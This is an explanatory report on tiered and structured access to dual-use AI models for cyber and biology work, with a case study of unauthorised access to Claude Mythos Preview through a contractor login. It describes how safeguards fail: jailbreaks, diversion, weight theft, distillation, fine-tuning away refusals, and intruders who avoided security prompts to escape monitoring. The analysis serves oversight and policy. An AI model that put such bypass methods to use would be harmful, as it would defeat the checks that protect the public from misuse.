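# Restricting access to dual-use AI models, and the limits of control over things that can be copied

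## What does restricting access to a dual-use technology involve?

A program that finds security flaws in software is useful both to people who want to repair the flaws and to people who want to break in through them. In February 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, spent two weeks using Claude Opus 4.6 to search the code of the Firefox web browser. The model found 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla, which maintains Firefox, classed 14 as high-severity and fixed most of the reported problems in the browser's next version. The researchers then gave the model the same flaws and asked it for working attacks. Several hundred attempts, costing about $4,000, produced two. Both were crude and worked only in a test environment from which the researchers had removed some of the browser's defences.

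A technology is dual-use when it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, often through the same action. In software security, that action is finding a flaw, which an engineer must do before repairing it and an intruder must do before attacking it. Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, but newer models do more of both. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla's count of the flaws found by an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports OpenAI's claim that its model helped build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel.

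Restricting access to a dual-use technology means letting some people use it and refusing others, rather than publishing it or keeping it in-house. AI developers usually do this through tiered access, which gives users more capability or fewer refusals as they pass stricter vetting. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Cyber went at first to a small number of approved customers. In a staged release, the developer admits wider groups or offers stronger versions over time, once it has seen what goes wrong. Revocation means taking back access after granting it.

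Restricting access to a dual-use model can involve vetting users as well as blocking harmful requests, because legitimate and malicious users may ask the same question. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) gives the example of asking which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher needs the answer, and so does someone who wants a virus to escape immunity. A filter that checks only the wording has to refuse both or help both. Asking users to explain themselves in the chat doesn't help much, because anyone can type a cover story. Wybitul therefore proposes evidence that is harder to fake, such as identity checks, institutional affiliation or a biosafety certificate, with stricter proof for riskier subjects. The design is untested, but Wybitul seems right that the missing information is about the user and that better analysis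 of requests won't supply it.

### A service and a file

How much control a developer keeps after giving someone access depends on what that person receives. A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers learned in training that turn an input into an output. They are stored in one or more files. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 405 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive.

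That makes the weights a copyable artefact, something people can duplicate at almost no cost without the holder losing it. Gene sequences and written laboratory methods are also copyable artefacts. The first copy is expensive to produce. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

When someone queries a model on the developer's servers, the model runs there and the user receives only the answer, not this file. Someone who has the file can run the model on their own machine or a rented one, which gives them three powers that the developer would otherwise hold.

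- Monitoring. The developer of a hosted model can log requests, look for patterns of abuse and tie them to an account. A local copy sends nothing back.
- Alteration. Whoever holds the weights can fine-tune them, that is, train the existing model further on a smaller set of data, which can change or remove its behaviour. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, noted in its 2024 report on open weights that such customisation typically takes far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. Refusals that the developer trained into the model can disappear this way, and the filters that ran beside it on the developer's servers need not run at all.
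- Withdrawal. In June 2026 Anthropic took two hosted models offline days after launch to comply with a US government directive, and two weeks later it restored one of them to a small group, as O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported. A developer has no such switch for a file on somebody else's disk.

Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through its interface, which can also weaken its safeguards. But the altered version stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can inspect or delete it.

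The asymmetry also concerns which decisions can be reversed. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, write that a developer can open a closed model later but can never close it again. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the spread of risk after publication as irreversible.

### Structured access

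*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) starts from the observation that an AI model is both information, which people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool, which people can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Shevlane calls this kind of controlled, arm's-length interaction between a user and an AI system "structured access".

He divides the controls into two groups. Use controls govern who may use the system, and for what. Some are built into the software and others are part of the procedure around it. For example, a developer who doesn't want a language model to give medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data, or could vet customers and turn away those who plan to use it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping the use controls by altering the system or building another one like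 it. The use controls depend on them, because users who can retrain a model can undo its trained refusals.

Shevlane criticizes an older way of thinking about risky research, in which the main decision is what to publish and what to hold back. He argues that this works for facts, because a government can disclose one fact about its arsenal and conceal another. But it works badly for know-how, because no amount of instruction lets a person achieve only the good ends. With too little they can't use the technology at all, and with enough they can use it for anything. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose makers at Microsoft worried about offensive outputs. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could use the model fully, and the rest couldn't use it at all. Shared information is also hard to control, he says,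 because whoever shares it can't take it back and the recipient can easily pass it on.

Shevlane's main example of the alternative was OpenAI's early handling of GPT-3, a 2020 language model. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers, classed uses as generally safe, forbidden or to be judged case by case, watched for violations, and could change the rules later. Shevlane also considered whether a developer could keep such control over a copy on the user's own hardware. Researchers had proposed weights that work only with a secret key, and networks designed to fail when someone tampers with them. A time-limited licence key could also give the developer a weak way to revoke access. He thought this kind of control would be difficult to achieve and worth attempting mainly where a permanent connection is impossible, as in a self-driving car.

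Because the scheme works by controlling reproduction, it can cover the developer's training code, its servers and the answers that leave them, but it can't restrict a rival that has its own data and computers and has never asked for access.

### From fully closed to fully open

There are several arrangements between secrecy and publication. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), written at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. The table follows a sevenfold version used by Bengio and colleagues, and its last column applies their point that nobody can roll back all the copies of a published file.

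| Level of access | What an outsider can do | Example | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) | Nothing to withdraw |
| Hosted | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 | Yes |
| API | Send requests from other software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Yes |
| API with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model on the provider's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Yes |
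| Open-weight | Download, run and alter the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | No |
| Weights, data and code, with licence limits | Also examine the data and run the training code, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) | No |
| Fully open | The same, without licence limits | GPT-J (EleutherAI), in Solaiman's classification | No |

The steps look even, but for control they aren't. Going from an application to an API gives the user more convenience and more room to experiment, and leaves the developer's powers where they were. Going from an API to open weights gives those powers away. Further down, the licence can forbid a use, and a court might punish it, but the file will run regardless. (The finer distinctions are also less settled than a table makes them look. Solaiman put BLOOM among the fully open systems.)

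A developer can vet people at almost any level of access, including downloads. NTIA, for example, mentions giving weights to approved researchers but not to the public. Solaiman warns that vetting is unreliable as a technical barrier, since the developer can't fully see whether recipients share a screen, lend a password or send the weights to someone else. She still considers it a useful obstacle.

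A staged release widens access over time, but the developer can lose control of the schedule. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months, and studied possible harms between releases. Shevlane thought model size was a poor way to limit harm, because the smaller versions were worse at everything, not just at dangerous tasks. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

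### Release and usable access

Even when a file is published, not everyone can use it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, argue that the debate about open and closed models has confused whether a component is available with whether people can use it in practice. They divide the second question into resourcing, technical usability and utility.

Resourcing mostly means paying for hardware. By one estimate, running Llama 3.1 405B at one byte per number takes at least eight of Nvidia's H100 processors, which cost about $25,000 each, or $200,000 in total, excluding the server. Running the model at its original precision and with its full capacity for long inputs raises the figure to $300,000. OpenAI never published GPT-4's weights, but using the model cost $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input at the time, so it was more accessible than Llama to someone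 who could pay that price but had no data centre.

Technical usability covers how much skill a user needs, and the interfaces and tools that lower that requirement. A chat window lets people use a model they could not have installed themselves, including people with bad intentions. Utility is how well the model serves the user's purpose, which can depend on whether it handles their language, accepts long enough documents, or comes with documentation that a researcher can work from.

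Because large models are expensive to run, publishing their weights doesn't let everyone use them, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to concentrate among well-resourced actors. But cost is a weak substitute for access controls, since it excludes anyone without money, honest or not, and admits any criminal group that has it. Users can also lower the cost by renting processors by the hour or by distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs so that it imitates the larger one's abilities. Solaiman and colleagues point to distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1 model, the smaller of which run on a personal computer.

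### Five ways a restriction can fail

Restricting access to a dual-use model works only if the right people get access, don't share it and follow the rules, and if nobody gets the same capability elsewhere. The restriction can fail in five ways.

- Misuse by an admitted user: someone passes the vetting and then uses the model for harm.
- Diversion: an admitted user passes access, or a copy, to someone whom the developer did not admit.
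- Bypass of safeguards, often called a jailbreak: a user gets the model to answer what its trained refusals and filters should block. Bengio and colleagues found that developers had made progress here and that attackers still succeeded at a high rate.
- Theft of the artefact: an intruder or an insider takes the weights themselves. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025.
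- Independent re-creation: someone else arrives at an equivalent capability, by training a model of their own or by distilling the restricted one. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders privileged access to AI, concedes that restrictions can't fully prevent this, nor theft, nor the use of open models just behind the leading ones.

A developer that hosts its model can revoke access after misuse. It can close the account of an approved user who does harm, or of a customer who has lent out a password, which also shuts out the borrower. If someone bypasses the safeguards, the developer can strengthen them for every user at once. These measures depend on the developer noticing the problem, and they only affect later use of the model. If the model has already written an exploit, whoever asked for it still has it and can copy it.

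Revoking access does nothing against theft, or against diversion when a copy of the weights was diverted. It also doesn't affect a rival who trained a model independently, since that rival had no access to lose. It can partly work against distillation, because the imitator needs a great many answers from the original model. A developer who recognises the pattern can cut off access before the imitator has collected them all, though the answers already gathered can still be used for training.

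## How do today's tiered programmes for AI models work?

OpenAI and Anthropic run the two largest tiered access programmes for AI models, both mainly for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Daybreak Access, also known by its older name, Trusted Access for Cyber, has two tiers above ordinary use, Blue and Red. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized. In both programmes, the model weights stay on the servers of the developer or a partner cloud company, and vetted customers get fewer refusals or a different model.

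Developers need such programmes because their ordinary safeguards also stop legitimate security work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally available models block most cyber work. SecurityWeek reported that one of them, Claude Opus 5, could search source code for flaws, but its filters blocked exploit writing, the search for flaws in compiled programs, and penetration testing, which is a simulated attack authorised by a system's owner. Anthropic's own apps sent blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

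### Relaxing a model or training another

A hosted model's safeguards include trained refusals and separate filters, called classifiers, which screen what users send and what the model returns. The developer can switch off the classifiers for only one approved account without changing the model's weights. Trained refusals are harder to lift for a single customer because they are part of the weights, and one solution is to train a second, more permissive model. Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red both relax the safeguards on existing models, and Daybreak Red also includes models that OpenAI trained for security work.

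OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) compares answers at three levels of access. The first request was for a working demonstration of a published flaw, which a security team might use to test a repair. Ordinary GPT-5.5 either flagged the chat or declined, offering a version checker and detection rules instead. The same model with trusted access built a vulnerable test server and a demonstration attack on it. The second request was to try the attack on a live internet address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which was trained separately, wrote a tool for attacking live targets, tried it on the local test server and reported that it had broken in.

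OpenAI chose these examples, so they show where it meant to draw the lines, not how reliably the models stay within them. Whether the second request is legitimate depends on who owns the address and whether they agreed. At the top level, OpenAI relies on vetting and the customer's legal promises to settle that.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (August 2026) reports an internal test of how often models comply with advanced requests, such as building chains of exploits or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, complied with 1.5% of them under standard safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters outside the model. GPT-5.6-Cyber, built on Sol and offered through Daybreak Red, complied with 95.0%. Removing the filters made little difference because Sol itself refused nearly all of these requests. The test covers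 attack techniques, but OpenAI intends Blue for work like malware analysis and checking patches, so the low rate doesn't mean Blue is useless.

A model that refuses less isn't necessarily more capable. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and didn't expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. It trained GPT-5.6-Cyber for skill as well, with mixed results. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on one benchmark for turning known flaws into working exploits, but worse on an evaluation that also graded the written report. OpenAI attributes the worse result to shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also scored higher on a harder exploit benchmark under the standard step limit.

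Anthropic creates its tiers mostly by relaxing the safeguards on one model, although the product names suggest separate models. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model. Fable is the general release, with safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas. Mythos has fewer safeguards and goes to vetted organisations. The two should perform alike where the safeguards don't intervene. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

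Anthropic also tested how much each tier of its programme unlocks. It used CyScenarioBench, in which a model has to plan and carry out cyber operations in several stages, and gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten challenges. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results:

- Without programme access, the safeguards stopped all 50 trials at the first prompt.
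- With Defense Access, they intervened at some point in 46 trials, and the model succeeded in the other four.
- With Red Team Access, they never intervened, and the model completed 34 trials.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) points out that 34 out of 50 is almost the same as the model's 67.6% success rate without safeguards. On these tasks, a Red Team customer therefore has more or less the unrestricted model. The test provides little evidence about safeguards blocking an approved defender's legitimate work, which Anthropic warns still happens in every tier.

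A developer can also share a model's abilities without letting the customer prompt it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Anthropic's Claude Security product therefore runs Mythos 5 in the background on code that the customer owns and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, so the customer can't ask Mythos for an exploit. This takes Shevlane's distinction between using a tool and holding the information a step further, because the user no longer operates the tool either. The arrangement suits routine scanning, but an investigator who has to follow an unexpected lead still needs direct access to the model.

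### From invited partners to open applications

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview to a smaller group that Anthropic selected itself. The group consisted of eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to search their own code and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic judged in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits, and said that it wouldn't release Mythos Preview generally and that a wider release of such models would have to wait for better safeguards.

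On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including companies in power, water and healthcare. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also joined. Anthropic looked for organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to allocate scarce access, but it leaves out nearly everyone. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools.

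Later that month Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it briefly took offline under the US government's directive. Fable 5 was Anthropic's first attempt to give the general public a Mythos-class model with the dangerous parts blocked. OpenAI introduced the Blue and Red tiers on 10 August and offered both through Amazon's cloud a day later (OpenAI, *Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026).

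On 6 October Anthropic combined Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had offered vetted security teams a single level of relaxed safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported that all three new tiers included Mythos 5.1. Glasswing members moved into the highest tier and needed no new approval for models they already used. Mythos 5.2 followed in November. At the end of that month, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced access for American public-sector teams through a government section of Amazon's cloud.

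Anthropic thus went from choosing members by name to checking applicants against published categories. The price also fell. Participants paid $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview once their credits ran out, while Mythos 5.2 starts at $8.

### The tiers in late 2026

The table shows what OpenAI tells applicants and what Anthropic tells applicants to its *Cyber Verification Program*. Phishing-resistant login means signing in with something that a fake website can't trick a user into giving away, such as a physical security key. An API key is a password-like code that software uses to reach a model.

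| Tier | What it unlocks | Who may apply | Evidence | Seats | Login and device security | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard use | General models with standard safeguards, for code review, threat modelling and patching | No application | None | No limit stated | Ordinary account | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on some general models, for malware analysis, incident response and checking patches | Organisations, and adults on a paid plan | Identity check for individuals; organisations may have to describe their work and security capabilities | No limit stated | Physical security key for individuals; separate rules for organisations | None stated |
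| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber, and fewer refusals on more general models, for penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations | Separate approval with stronger verification | No limit stated | Additional access controls | None stated |
| GPT-6 Cyber | OpenAI's newer security model | Organisations with Daybreak Red | Further approval for this model | No limit stated | Verified security setup; API requests only from approved network addresses | None stated |
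| Anthropic, Defense | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Identity or business verification; description of the work | No default limit | Multi-factor login and API keys replaced weekly; from 15 December 2026, phishing-resistant login and no long-lived keys | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Penetration testing, offensive tools, exploit development | Organisations | Proof of an established testing team or firm | 75 | Phishing-resistant login, company-controlled devices, network controls, background checks | Two weeks, currently longer |
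| Anthropic, Specialized | Attack tests on critical infrastructure; research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Proof of authority to test such systems; account of what Red Team Access blocks | 25 | As for Red Team, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices | None set |

Anthropic gives every tier the same recent models, including Mythos 5.2, and varies the safeguards. OpenAI also varies which models have reduced safeguards in each tier. Blue, for example, reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol but keeps standard safeguards on its successors, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol, and on Astra, which OpenAI had delayed after tests showed critical hacking abilities. Only Red users get fewer refusals on those three models, though OpenAI says it is working on extending this to Blue for Astra. The safeguards Blue customers face therefore depend on how OpenAI classes each new model,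 and choosing a newer one can mean more refusals.

Approval alone doesn't loosen the safeguards in most cases. At OpenAI, an administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular people or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app the user must then switch it on for a request. Anthropic's business customers assign access to a role or a separate workspace. In the developer console, every administrator counts towards the Red Team or Specialized seat limit, and if an organisation goes over it, all its workspaces lose programme access until it is back within the limit. These rules keep an approved company from becoming an approved crowd. (Anthropic's instructions on API keys don't quite fit together. Applicants for the upper tiers attest that they replace their keys every week, while the setup steps for the console require them to turn keys off.)

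**Data retention.** Monitoring requires data to inspect. Anthropic requires customers in the programme to let it retain data, by default for 30 days with Mythos models. Customers who already have an exemption for its Mythos or Fable models can keep that exemption in the programme, for internal use. Anthropic is preparing a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards that would run automated checks on data stored in the customer's own cloud. OpenAI's Daybreak approval doesn't include permission to use its models without data retention, which OpenAI handles separately. If a GPT-6 Cyber project has that permission, the customer must also set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing.

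**Serving customers.** A security company could use its product to give a restricted model to clients the developer hasn't vetted. OpenAI therefore forbids resale and any use of Daybreak by outside customers. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes the exception, a partner programme that lets approved companies such as Cisco and Cloudflare build OpenAI's cyber capabilities into their products. Anthropic approves each outside service separately. It accepts managed services, in which the security company's staff operate the model and the client sees only finished work. It also accepts defensive products whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output, if data retention is on. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts.

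**Forbidden uses.** In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system with traffic), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request that states a malicious purpose. OpenAI bans work on systems that the customer neither owns nor has explicit permission to test. In May it said that safeguards for GPT-5.5 with trusted access would still block credential theft, among other things. Yet in August it showed GPT-5.6-Cyber answering a request for a tool to read a browser's protected login data on a Mac, which three less permissive setups refused. The ban at this level therefore depends mostly on the purpose of the work and very little on the technique.

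Meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee admission. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists grounds for refusal that have little to do with skill: a risk that someone could divert the capabilities, a legal environment in which a government could compel access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or law-enforcement bodies. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

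### Three applicants

Suppose an independent researcher thinks she has found a flaw in a widely used open-source library and wants to confirm it before telling the maintainers. At Anthropic, she can apply only for Defense Access. She needs a paid plan, a physical passport or other government-issued photo ID, a description of her work, and a phone, since she may have to take a live selfie. A record of reporting flaws helps. Persona, an identity-checking company, stores the ID and selfie, and Anthropic does not keep them on its own systems. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. If approved, she can use Mythos 5.2 to analyse and confirm the flaw. Independent bug-hunting counts as internal use, so she needs a second approval only if she does it for a client.

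At OpenAI she can apply for Daybreak Blue. She first registers at least two secure sign-in methods, including a physical security key, and stores recovery keys, because OpenAI then disables password login and ordinary email recovery. She then verifies her identity and waits for a decision. If she is approved, GPT-6 Sol refuses fewer of her requests, but the standard safeguards still apply on Astra. She can't get help with a full chain of exploits through either programme, because neither accepts individual applications for its offensive tiers, however competent the applicant. An organisation gives the developer more to check, because it has administrators, contracts and a business registration.

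A penetration-testing firm with 40 testers has an easier time. It needs one suitable credential in its own name for Anthropic's Red Team tier. This can be an accreditation from a testing body or a recent credit for a flaw in the public CVE catalogue, which seems a much lower bar. A small firm without an accepted credential can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. The firm must also attest to the device and network controls and the background checks. While it waits, Anthropic gives it Defense Access if it qualifies. Red Team approval covers the firm's own systems. To test a bank that has hired it, the firm must register a managed service, which takes about another week, and its staff must review whatever the bank receives.

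OpenAI would send the same firm to Daybreak Red and GPT-5.6-Cyber. Its rules let users test other people's systems if the owners explicitly authorise it, so the firm's own testers can apparently work on the bank's network without a second approval. They can't give the bank a login or connect the model to a service the bank uses. The firm has to apply again if it wants GPT-6 Cyber.

The hardest case is an electricity company's own red team, the staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company for Anthropic's Specialized tier, and Anthropic directs most infrastructure operators to Defense Access. The red team would probably start one level up, at Red Team Access. It would need proof of the company's security programme, an entry in the sector's registry, the name of its leader, and confirmation that someone with authority over the systems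 approves each test in advance. It would also need certified members, published work or a redacted test report. Red Team Access still blocks tests of high-risk safety systems. To qualify for the Specialized tier, the team must show that it has authority to test those systems and list what Red Team Access prevents it from doing. Anthropic then reviews the organisation together with the US government, with no target date. Even after approval, only team members named in the application can have a seat, and causing physical damage remains prohibited.

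OpenAI has no separate tier for critical infrastructure. The grid team would apply for Daybreak Red like the testing firm, and then for GPT-6 Cyber if it needed the newer model. That is simpler for the applicant, but the published rules contain no special provisions for systems where a mistake could cut off power to a city. The grid company's ordinary defenders have another route through Anthropic, which launched a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program on 8 October (Anthropic, 2026). The program provides models, on-site engineers and threat research to the people who protect such systems.

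### Access for life scientists

Both companies also relax safeguards for some biologists, but they have published less detail about this. Select institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI can request an application to its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* through their account representative. OpenAI considers the institution's biosafety and security controls and what it plans to do. Approved users get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weapons or other acute risks.

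Anthropic runs a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which researchers can apply for access to the advanced biological capabilities of Mythos 5.2. Approval for security work doesn't extend to biology, or vice versa. If a company has Specialized Access for its security team, the ordinary biology safeguards still apply, and its laboratory would have to apply separately.

The cyber programmes rely heavily on a requirement that the customer own the system or have permission to attack it. Biologists can't offer a comparable guarantee, because an accident with a pathogen could harm people who never agreed to the experiment, and no single owner can consent for them. The vetting therefore depends more on the institution's own safety controls.

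## Do the tiers hold while the developer keeps the weights?

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a handful of people it had not invited reportedly began using Claude Mythos Preview. They belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord, where members look for information about unreleased AI models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made the story public on 21 April. If the account is right, this was diversion without a copy, since people outside the programme used the model while its weights stayed where they were.

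### The Mythos Preview access

Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person, who supplied screenshots and a live demonstration of the model. The demonstration is good evidence that the group had a working connection. The account of how the group got in and what it did afterwards rests mostly on that person's word.

One member of the group reportedly worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group combined this member's login with information from a data leak at Mercor, an AI training startup. The leak helped them guess the new model's web address, because Anthropic's addresses for its models follow a regular pattern. Bloomberg's source also claimed the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

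Anthropic confirmed much less. The company said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", according to a statement quoted in The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. It had found no evidence that the access went beyond the vendor's environment or affected its own core systems. Outsiders could not tell which vendor was involved, and Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* described the full scope of the access as unclear.

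The access lasted at least two weeks. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on 23 April, citing Bloomberg, that the group could still use the model. Anthropic does not appear to have published when the access ended, what its investigation found, or whether anyone else used the same route.

The group reportedly gave the model harmless tasks, such as building simple websites. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* adds that the members avoided prompts about security so that Anthropic would not notice them. If so, monitoring failed to detect the intruders but may still have limited what they did, because requests for exploits are the kind that attract attention.

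The control that failed seems to have been authorisation inside the vendor's environment rather than vetting, since the group never applied for access. A contractor's login should open only the models the contractor needs, so that someone who guesses another model's address gets an error message. Detection seems to have failed too, because Anthropic said it was investigating a report, which suggests that it learned of the access from journalists. The Next Web calls the incident as much a vendor security failure as a failure of model governance. That seems fair, although Anthropic presumably decided which of its models the vendor's systems could reach.

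Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026) asks why anyone should assume that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies had not also gained access to the model. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that China had already breached it. Neither offers evidence. But the reported method took an insider's login and a good guess, and an intelligence service could easily manage both.

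### Cutting off access

The group could connect to the model but had no copy of its weights, so Anthropic could end the access without identifying the group's members. It could cancel the contractor's login, block the model in the vendor's environment, or shut that environment down.

The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how quickly a developer can revoke access. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the government's order, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

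The older Mythos Preview stayed available to some members of Glasswing, including Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos. Enisa, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had by this account been invited but not yet admitted when it learned that it would no longer get access. A developer can therefore revoke access as selectively as its records allow. Anthropic could sort its customers by organisation but not, at short notice, by nationality.

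### What verification proves

A developer can't tell from a request who is asking or under what authorisation, so vetting has to establish both. In its account of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic says it expected to keep blocking penetration testing and exploit development on the model until it had better ways to limit these uses to people it could trust.

Verification mainly establishes who the applicant is. An identity document and a live selfie show that the applicant is probably the person on the document. Business records and a company login show that the employer exists and that the applicant works there. None of this shows what the applicant intends to do, which can also change after approval.

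Authorisation is harder still to check, because it applies to a particular job rather than a person. A tester may have a bank's permission to attack its website this week but not its payment system, and may have no permission at all next month. To check this properly, the developer would have to confirm for every test that the target address belongs to the bank and that someone with the authority to approve the test has done so. Current programmes mostly accept the customer's promise that the work is authorised.

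Biologists' access raises similar problems. In *BioTIER*, Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) recommend giving verified scientists access to dual-use information under their institution's oversight. They warn that users may share or fake credentials, that institutions differ in how well they can supervise, and that intent is harder to verify than identity. They don't estimate how common these obstacles are. The Mythos case shows that a borrowed login can work, but we can't infer from one incident how often people resell, steal or misuse verified accounts.

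**Seat limits.** Lindner thought a leak of Mythos was bound to happen, because about 40 companies had access and thousands of their employees could probably use it. If each user independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak in a year among *n* users is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which rises as more users get access.

| Organisations | Users in each | Total users | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
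|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 75 | 3,000 | 26% |
| 200 | 75 | 15,000 | 78% |
| 200 | 25 | 5,000 | 39% |

The individual risk is invented, but 200 is roughly the number of organisations that had Mythos Preview by June, and 75 and 25 are the seat limits in Anthropic's two upper tiers. Limiting seats lowers the risk considerably, but a programme that keeps admitting organisations will eventually cancel out the gain. A limit also doesn't stop a dishonest person who holds one of the seats.

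A physical security key protects an account from a thief who has only the password. It does less to stop an owner who wants to share access, because the owner can sign in and let someone else type. Company-controlled devices make such sharing harder, particularly when the two people are in different places.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that keeping Fable 5 logs for 30 days causes real problems with customers but lets the company study and fix bypasses. After a tip-off, investigators can also use the logs to see which account was active and what its other requests were. Thirty days would have covered the two weeks between the launch of Mythos Preview and Bloomberg's report, but would not cover an intrusion discovered two months after it happened.

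*Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as combining zero data retention with automated monitoring. Under this arrangement, an investigation of a dishonest customer might depend on records that the customer controls.

Logs of what people type would not have revealed much about the Discord group, whose requests looked ordinary. Anthropic would have had a better chance of detecting the group by checking which accounts connected to which models, and from where. Even those checks may miss an approved tester who attacks a company that never hired him, because his account, device and requests all look normal. The developer may only find out after the attack, when the victim complains. The logs can then help establish what happened, and that prospect may deter some people.

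### Testing Fable 5's safeguards

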